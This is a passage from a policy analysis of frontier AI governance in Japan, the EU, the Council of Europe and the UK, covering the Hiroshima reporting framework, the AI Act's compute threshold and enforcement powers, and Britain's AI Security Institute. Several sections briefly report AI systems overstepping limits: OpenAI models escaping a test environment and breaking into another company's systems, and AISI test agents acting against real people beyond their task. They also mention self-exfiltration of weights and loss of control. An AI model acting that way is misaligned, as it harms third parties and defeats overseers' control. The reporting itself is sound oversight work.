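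The Friends Group first met in person in February 2025, when members presented their AI policies to each other, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. At a second meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, members produced an action plan for the coming year. The planned activities are modest and all voluntary. The ministry's Japanese-language summary, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, lists workshops with Thailand and the OECD, and seminars and shared web pages involving Egypt, Singapore and companies such as Anthropic and Google.

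One item central to Japan's ambitions is a study of how the reporting framework fits with national rules and how two different frameworks can be made to work together. Three participants signed up for it: the Japanese ministry, Singapore's media and technology regulator, and Fayston Preparatory School, the Korean school that also files reports. The group has nearly sixty members, and more governments would presumably have joined the study if they had thought it urgent.

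The group has widened the audience for the Hiroshima texts more than it has changed companies' conduct. In January 2026, the OECD's eligibility rules barred organisations from 13 of the group's member countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, from filing reports, even though their governments had endorsed the reporting system.

### Japan's domestic model

Japan took much the same approach at home. In February 2024 a team from the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed a law that would make developers of advanced AI notify and report to the government. Ichikawa thinks the party was less concerned about harm in Japan than about criticism for inadequate legislation if such systems caused trouble abroad. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025 and which took full effect on 1 September, contained no duty to notify or report.

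The Act is mainly about promoting AI. It created a headquarters, led by the prime minister and made up of all cabinet ministers, to draw up a national AI plan. Companies should cooperate with government measures, but refusing is not an offence. Article 16 lets the government collect information, analyse cases where improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and then give guidance or advice. Penalties come only from other laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and product safety.

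The AI Guidelines for Business give companies more practical advice. Two ministries published them in April 2024, merging older guidance and writing the Hiroshima principles directly into the text. These guidelines are voluntary too, and Ichikawa says they often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms.

The Japan AI Safety Institute supplies technical expertise. Japan announced it the month after the Bletchley summit, where the British and American institutes began. The institute's July 2025 strategy prioritizes methods for evaluating AI systems and the quality of their data, especially in healthcare and robotics. These priorities are sensible for a country that mostly applies AI in industry, but they are quite different from testing whether a frontier model can help build a weapon. Ichikawa also doubts that the government has enough specialists to carry out the Act, since Japanese officials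 usually stay for life and few outside two ministries know much about AI.

### Japan as a link between legal systems

Hiroki Habuka's CSIS paper *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* makes the fullest case for Japan as an intermediary. He calls the aim "pluralistic interoperability", meaning that countries would keep laws that reflect their own values and connect them through shared principles, standards and reporting practices. He contrasts this with the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, which he sees as an attempt to spread the administration's values along with American technology.

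Japan's approach differs from Europe's more in enforcement than in content. EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation and control quality, and authorities can act when a provider skips a required step. Japan's guidelines recommend largely the same steps, but Japanese authorities generally don't act until a harmful result breaks an existing law. A company could therefore do the work once and use it both to comply with EU law and to follow Japan's guidelines.

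CSIS argued in 2024 that the Hiroshima code could help in two ways. Even without new laws, customers could refer to it in contracts, and courts could consult it when deciding whether a developer had been careless. Legislators could also copy its contents into national rules or cite it directly. Japan has done something close to this with its business guidelines.

Ichikawa also argues that Japan has diplomatic advantages. It is on fairly good terms with both Washington and Brussels, and as the only Asian member of the G7 it can ease suspicions that global standards are a Western project. This is plausible, and the growth of the Friends Group supports it. But good relations only give Japan access to negotiations, and interoperability also requires a regulator to accept evidence prepared for another body.

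The OECD states that taking part in the Hiroshima framework does not amount to compliance with any other framework, or equivalence to it, so a developer with a Hiroshima report still has to satisfy European law separately. *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025) notes that many companies in the first round of reports cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. This suggests that European law was shaping the reports, and only weakly supports the idea of influence in the other direction. So far, Hiroshima has supplied a common vocabulary and a place to publish, which would make mutual recognition easier if governments wanted it.

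### The problem of reckless companies

Voluntary codes work best on companies that were already willing to behave well. Ichikawa, who favours them, concedes that malicious actors will ignore guidelines. Ichikawa argues that voluntary codes may work in Japan because most Japanese businesses accept such norms as part of their relationship with the government. That is the main reason to expect the model to work there, but developers in California or China have no comparable relationship with the Japanese government, which is a reason to doubt that it will work elsewhere.

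Defenders can answer that a public list puts pressure on developers who stay off it. A hospital or bank choosing a supplier could ask why one developer reports and another does not, and a government could favour reporters when it buys software. Bogen and colleagues recommend this, which implies that it was not yet common practice. Until buyers do it, developers lose little by staying off the list. Absence also does not prove that a company is careless, because it may publish detailed safety documents elsewhere.

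Taking part does not prove that a company works safely either. Under the code, developers should test dangerous capabilities in secure environments. OpenAI filed its first report in April 2025, and in July 2026 two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. A questionnaire without independent checks could hardly have prevented that. The objection to voluntary reporting is therefore strongest for the dangers that worry governments most, where a single failure may cause unacceptable harm. It matters less for routine practices such as documentation, where progress by most companies is useful even if a few do not improve.

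### The turn towards binding rules in 2026

Japan's government has since moved some way towards the critics. In June 2026 it published a draft revision of its national AI plan, six months after the original. The draft warns of AI-assisted cyberattacks and proposes closer work with foreign agencies and developers. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* links the draft to advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the G7's digital ministers discussed the security of frontier AI in October, and that the chair's statement left open the creation of a high-level expert group.

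The larger change concerns the AI Promotion Act, which a government working group of seven lawyers, academics and business representatives began reviewing on 28 October. Some members thought that collecting information voluntarily under Article 16 worked only partly, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. They also pointed out that the article applies once someone's rights have been violated, which is late if the concern is a large attack.

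On 11 November officials showed the group an outline of binding rules, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 described in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The outline classifies AI systems by capability and risks by type, and proposes new law only for systems above a certain capability that pose one of a few specified risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else.

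| | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Outline of 11 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' duties | Cooperate with government measures | Take safety measures against specified risks |
| Information | Government collects it; companies answer voluntarily | Companies report to the government |
| Government powers | Guidance and advice | Recommendations, then orders |
| Penalties | None | For disobeying an order |

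This is only an outline, and the group has yet to settle the hardest questions, including where to set the capability threshold. The officials' papers compare the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute with the 10^26 used in California and other American states. One member argued for measuring capabilities as well, because the compute needed to reach a given capability will fall. The choice will affect Japan's role abroad. If Japan adopts a threshold that developers already have to track, they can reuse their existing classification. A third threshold would add to the divergence between jurisdictions that Japan has spent three years trying to reduce.

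Another open question is how Japan could make foreign companies obey. At the October meeting, members worried that a law Japan could not enforce abroad would burden only domestic firms. They also asked what to do about open-weight models whose developers nobody can identify. On 11 November the group heard from the Japanese companies NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, as well as Google and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Safety Institute's role is also undecided, and could become much more important if companies had to give the government information that someone then needed to evaluate.

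Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has backed the review. On 9 November she told a French-hosted meeting by video that advanced AI brought new dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and that countries had to cooperate because the effects cross borders. She also said that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026). She did not sign the meeting's declaration, although Sakana AI did (Ziegler, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, 2026). Two weeks later another government panel began talks on liability for AI (*Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*, 2026).

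Japan has also continued to build ties with individual countries and regions. In April it agreed with France to set up a high-level dialogue on AI, with safety as one of three themes, and held its first strategic dialogue on AI with India, according to *AI Diplomacy* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In March it brought AI officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries to Japan. A summit in Japan would give it a chance to ask these partners for something firmer than another voluntary plan, such as a promise to accept each other's test results or incident reports. Its own legislation would make the request more credible, because everything Japan has asked of companies so far has been voluntary.

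## Europe's binding rules

The European Union already has the kind of law that Japan is considering. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It creates duties for developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that breach these duties. The Act also regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. EU lawmakers have postponed most of the rules on those uses but left the duties for advanced models in place.

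### Developers outside Europe

Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers who place a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market once it is available in the EU, whether through a download, an app, a cloud service or an interface for other software. A Californian company that lets German customers use its model, even for free, is therefore a provider and must appoint a representative in the EU before making the model available there.

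The Act exempts most research before release, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains some exceptions. Even before release, a developer that plans to release an advanced model must notify the Commission, document the training and assess risks that arise during development. These duties cover only models intended for the market, so they probably did not apply to the OpenAI research prototype that escaped in July 2026.

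### The compute threshold

The stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models and others with an equivalent impact. Legislators chose training compute as the first test. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as one of the most capable unless its developer can show otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026.

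Take a language model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 15 trillion tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of one). Developers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token. About two of the six are for making a prediction, and the other four are for working out how to improve it. The total is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

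This is 3.6 times the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, but even a figure 30% lower, about 2.5 × 10^25, would be well above the threshold. The model would cross it after roughly 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through training. The developer should not wait until then to tell the Commission, because the law's two-week deadline starts when the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold. Companies reserve chips for such a run long in advance, so they usually know before the run ends.

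The guidelines also specify which computation counts. If a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial training data and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Computation for safety tests and failed experiments does not count. When a smaller model learns from a larger one, a technique called distillation, the computation used to train the larger model does not count either. A developer could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, distil it into a small one using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and have a very capable small model below the threshold.

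In such cases, the Commission can designate a model individually, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It can consider the model's test results, the number of users and the tools the model can operate. Developers above the threshold can argue that their model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a failed challenge does not postpone them.

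The Commission estimated in early 2025 that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. That is a small sum for the leading companies. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026. The Commission can change it without reopening the whole Act, which partly addresses the worry that a legal threshold will stay wrong for years.

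### What developers must do

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out the four main duties. Developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the development, release or use of the model. They must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also secure the model, and the data centres that run it, against attack.

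The Commission interprets the duty to report serious incidents broadly, to include cyberattacks, theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems, as well as deaths and major disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers must report these incidents "without undue delay". Developers of open-weight models have the same duties if their models pose systemic risk, although the Act exempts smaller open models from some paperwork. The Commission notes that these developers may need to address the risks before release.

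Much of this resembles the Hiroshima code, but the Act's requirements are legally binding. The Act is still far from a licensing system. Developers do not need a government's permission to release a model, and Article 55 does not set a level of risk at which they must stop or require anyone outside the company to do the testing.

### The Code of Practice

The voluntary Code of Practice translates these general duties into concrete steps. Thirteen independent experts wrote it after a consultation with nearly 1,000 participants. It appeared on 10 July 2025, two months late and three weeks before the duties began to apply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

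Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to write a framework for managing severe risks, analyse each model against it, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they proceed. They give the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release. They also promise to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can find no qualified evaluator. The Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators may use inconsistent methods at first, and plans to take this into account. A larger weakness is that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories could follow the Code faithfully and make opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

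About 26 companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and, according to TechInformed, accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". No Chinese developer signed. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path.

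The Code is voluntary, but Meta's refusal to sign it does not exempt the company from the Act. Meta has to show that it complies in other ways, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and the Commission warns that companies in this position may receive more requests for information and access. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories are following the Code, and it may reduce a fine if they have kept their commitments.

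The Code appeals to companies partly because they helped shape it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, recommended it to developers as "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. That helps explain why so many signed, but it also suggests that the Code required little that they were unwilling to do.

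### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the duties applied but the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

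Two weeks earlier, the European Commission adopted detailed rules for its evaluations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request a model's source code, its weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators can receive every level of access that the developer's own staff have. They can also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests they run. A developer that knew the tests could prepare its next model for them.

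The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, after checking their business ties to developers over at least the previous 12 months. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond in writing to the preliminary findings. In its comments on the draft, CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection of models' security. The security concern is reasonable, since every additional copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves. The final rules require outside experts to have suitable security, but still allow access to the weights.

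Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching regulatory powers that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Commission does not seem eager to use them. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says that the Commission will turn to formal powers if those discussions are not enough. This approach may work well with companies that want to comply, but it makes enforcement hard to judge from outside, because a discussion that leads a company to fix a dangerous flaw looks the same as one that achieves nothing.

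The Office's capacity is also uncertain. It has a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent scientists, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may be the best source of information about unreleased models. But in July EU lawmakers thought it necessary to write that the Office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Without such staff, the Office can make little use of its legal right to inspect a model's weights.

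### The postponed duties

The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and the EU adopted them on 8 July 2026 as the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The main change delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category from models with systemic risk. An AI system is high-risk because of its use, for example in recruitment or as a safety component of a medical device, even if the model inside it is quite small.

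| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
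| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This exception matters less every month because developers have since replaced most of their leading models.

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the rules. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. The Omnibus also weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Companies now need only take measures that support such understanding. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give the Code of Practice general validity across the EU by a formal act, so the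 Code remains one way among others to show compliance.

Some of the changes, however, strengthened oversight. The AI Office became the sole supervisor of most AI systems built by the same corporate group as the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. This should make it harder for a large company to exploit differences between national regulators.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies apply EU rules worldwide. They do this because they need European customers and find it cheaper to make one version of a product than two. Governments may then copy the rules, sometimes at the request of domestic companies that already follow them.

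Frontier models should suit this mechanism quite well. Developers usually sell the same model in Europe and America, so removing a dangerous capability for European customers removes it for everyone. Stronger data-centre security likewise protects the model from theft wherever its users live. But other duties are easy to confine to Europe. A company can tell only its European users that its chatbot is a machine, or release a new model in Europe a few months later than elsewhere.

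The evidence that this is happening is weaker than the theory. Nearly all the leading American developers signed at least the Code's safety chapter, and many companies mentioned EU legislation in their Hiroshima reports. The Commission says most of the relevant developers are putting the Code into practice. But several of them had already promised to manage severe risks in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the Code appeared, and might have tested their models in much the same way without it. Bertuzzi (2025) also reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which gave developers a selfish reason to sign.

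Better evidence would be a case where a developer delayed a release worldwide, or improved its security in America, because of a European requirement. The Commission's announcements give no such example. The Commission may know of some from its confidential discussions, but foreign governments and customers can't learn from cases that aren't public.

Europe's rules have also had limited influence on other governments so far. Japan's officials have considered the European compute threshold alongside the higher American one. If Japan chose the higher number, Europe would have helped persuade it that it needed a threshold, but not what the threshold should be.

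Late standards and complaints from European industry explain the concessions in the Omnibus better than American pressure does, though American objections may have added to the pressure. The main beneficiaries of the delay include European manufacturers that build AI into their products, while the rules for frontier models, which affect mostly American companies, survived. In the same month, the Commission gave itself access to those companies' model weights. Critics see the Omnibus as proof that Europe is retreating under pressure from industry and from the US administration, which had criticised the Code in 2025. They are partly right, since the delays gave businesses much of what they wanted, and postponing its own rules makes Europe less persuasive when it recommends them to others.

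The Commission could still retreat less visibly, by keeping all its powers but never using them against a large American developer for fear of a trade dispute. The first months of enforcement are too short a period to show whether it will. For now, it is reasonable to expect a Brussels effect in frontier AI, and some evidence supports this. The case is strongest for testing and security, where a developer would find it awkward to maintain two standards.

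### The Council of Europe's convention

A law that depends on market access cannot oblige foreign governments to do anything. Europe has also tried to influence them through declarations and a treaty. The declarations include the 2026 texts, which the Commission and several member states backed and France helped bring about. The Council of Europe adopted the treaty, a convention on AI, in May 2024 and opened it to countries outside Europe (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

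The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to decommissioning. Governments that join would have to follow principles such as transparency, accountability and equal treatment. They would also have to assess the risks and effects of AI systems, give people a way to seek a remedy when a system violates their rights, and set up effective oversight. These duties are general and include no compute threshold or required tests for dangerous capabilities, so a government could meet all of them without examining a frontier model.

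The treaty always covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Each party chooses how to deal with other companies, and Norway and Ukraine chose differently. The measures a party chooses must fit the treaty's purpose, but the wording allows voluntary guidance. Negotiators needed some flexibility to attract countries that had no general AI law and did not want one. As a result, two countries can ratify the same text and leave their companies with very different duties.

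National security is a second gap. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is outside the convention. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so neither text restricts how an army or intelligence service uses a powerful model. The convention also exempts most research and development before release, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. These exemptions probably made it easier for countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel to sign.

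The convention was not in force in late October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe member states, the EU, and five non-member countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania had signed in 2026. Only the EU had ratified the convention. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

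According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait that begins with the fifth ratification. Even if the four missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027. A later date is much more likely, because none of the 15 member states that signed had ratified by October, more than two years after the first of them signed.

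## The United Kingdom from Bletchley to the proposed Manchester Compact

The United Kingdom has no general AI law, and its market is too small to make many foreign developers change their models. It has tried to lead in quicker ways, by bringing governments together and testing frontier models in a government institute. Both efforts began around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, wants to use them to secure an agreement among the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

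### From safety to opportunity

At Bletchley, the United States and China both signed a warning that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, but China did not join a narrower statement on safety testing. The British government also launched its testing institute at the summit, and participants backed a review of the science led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU named innovation and inclusion as shared goals alongside safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also promised to prepare proposals for the following summit on the thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks. China attended but did not sign. Governments had still not agreed on any thresholds when the following summit opened.

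France dropped the word "safety" from the title of its AI Action Summit in February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which dealt mainly with access, jobs and energy use. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance objected to excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement was not clear enough about how global governance would work in practice and avoided the harder questions about national security.

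India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 moved further in the same direction. The New Delhi Declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through skills, access to computing power and economic growth, and it relies on voluntary measures for safety. Developers made promises in New Delhi too, but these concerned statistics on how people use AI and tests in more languages. India announced 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations. The number may have risen since, because governments can join such texts late, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration.

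| Summit | Signatories of the main declaration | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Signed |

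This shift happened partly because later hosts invited more countries, most of which have no frontier developer and worry more about being left without AI than about losing control of it. Another reason is that the American administration that took office in January 2025 disliked talk of safety. A wider list of signatories gives a declaration more legitimacy, and India could fairly say that its summit dealt with what most of the world wanted to discuss. But the New Delhi declaration gave signatories no new duty to test models or report incidents. Diplomats returned to misuse and loss of control only in the autumn of 2026, outside the original series.

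### What companies promised in Seoul

The most specific promises of the summit series came from companies. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

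About twelve of the 20 developers published a framework in time, although xAI's was only a draft. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that missed the deadline. The overall result was respectable for a voluntary promise, since few developers had such a framework before Seoul. The practice also lasted, and the EU later asked for similar frameworks in its Code of Practice.

It is harder to judge whether companies follow their frameworks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul promise of openness, because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March but had not published details of the safety tests until weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

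As under the EU's Code, companies write their own thresholds, and they can also change them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little while others carried on. Both companies were responding to the competitive pressure that common rules should remove. The companies' promise not to build models that were too dangerous went further than anything governments signed at these summits, but no government could enforce it.

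### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's group published an interim version of its review for the Seoul summit, a full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The British institute provides the secretariat. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the experts decide the final text. Governments have more control over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line. The looser arrangement lets the experts publish faster and write more frankly, but governments can more easily ignore the result.

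British ministers have used the report to justify their own policy. In a 2025 letter to Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle, then the technology secretary, cited the first edition's warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

The United States supported the 2025 edition and commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, but declined to endorse the final version. American scientists still worked on the report, and the refusal did not change its evidence. The loss is political, because governments that want common thresholds first need to agree roughly on what models can do, and the country with most of the leading developers has not endorsed the main document written for that purpose.

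### The AI Security Institute

The institute grew out of a government taskforce that started in 2023 with £100 million. By 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year. Ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration, and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. It left questions such as bias to others.

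The AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology, and looks for ways around developers' safeguards. By December 2025 it had got around the safeguards of every system it tested, although this was becoming harder. An expert needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

The institute has influence abroad partly because it gives its tools away. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that evaluators in several countries, including the United States, use its free testing software, Inspect. They also credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released and with attracting specialists who could earn more in industry. The international network of institutes completed its first guide to good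 testing practice in July 2026 (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it then restricted internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, and that it could resume most of the work by 1 October. The accident was embarrassing for a body that hopes to write standards for others, but the institute reported the failure publicly and explained the repairs, as the UK government wants developers to do.

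### Access to models

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, which mattered little until some developers stopped cooperating in September 2026. Anthropic declined to give the institute its latest model before release, according to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026). On 24 September it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

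The White House wanted to ensure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) includes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The administration soon changed its mind, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release, as relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, the interruption had lasted 17 days.

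After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the UK Parliament published a letter asking ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. MPs summoned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a hearing on 13 October about requiring independent tests before release.

The governing Labour Party had promised such a law in its 2024 manifesto, which pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in oliritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). More than two years later, the government had still not passed it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted in November that only legislation could give the institute a right of access.

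A British law would solve only part of the problem. Parliament could require tests of any frontier model offered in the United Kingdom, much as the EU does for its own market. If the White House then told a developer to withhold its model, the developer would have to disobey one government or delay its British release. It would probably choose the delay, since Britain is the smaller market. The law would still help in the more common case, where Washington has no objection but the developer finds testing inconvenient.

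### Burnham's plan of 30 November 2026

Burnham announced his plan to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The day before, he had received a letter from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that this had brought closer the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

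*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes more of the letter, in which the directors wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. As an indication of how much research AI already does, they wrote that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. That figure measures how much AI the company used, and the agents' work may have been worth more or less.

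In response, Burnham called for an international agreement on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
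- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could start on openness and independent checks immediately. The EU already requires incident reports, and several institutes know how to test models. The guardrail on control is much harder. If the directors are right that no method can ensure a model behaves as intended, a government that agreed to it today would be promising something no developer can deliver. Negotiators would have to turn it into a procedure, such as a duty to stop training when specified warning signs appear, and then agree on the signs.

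Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will adopt the guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" when he hosts their summit in November 2027. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, asked companies to work with the institute, and created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The government's latest budget added £500 million for AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute will get only some of it.

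The domestic measures in the announcement mostly dealt with cyberattacks. A few days earlier, an attack that Burnham said was probably AI-assisted had disrupted the department that pays pensions and benefits. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would help the country withstand attacks, but the duties listed in the announcement would fall on the likely victims, not on the companies that train frontier models.

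### The promised standards

The institute is supposed to publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 leaders meet in Miami. According to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), that meeting is on 14 and 15 December. As of 5 December, the standards did not appear to have been published.

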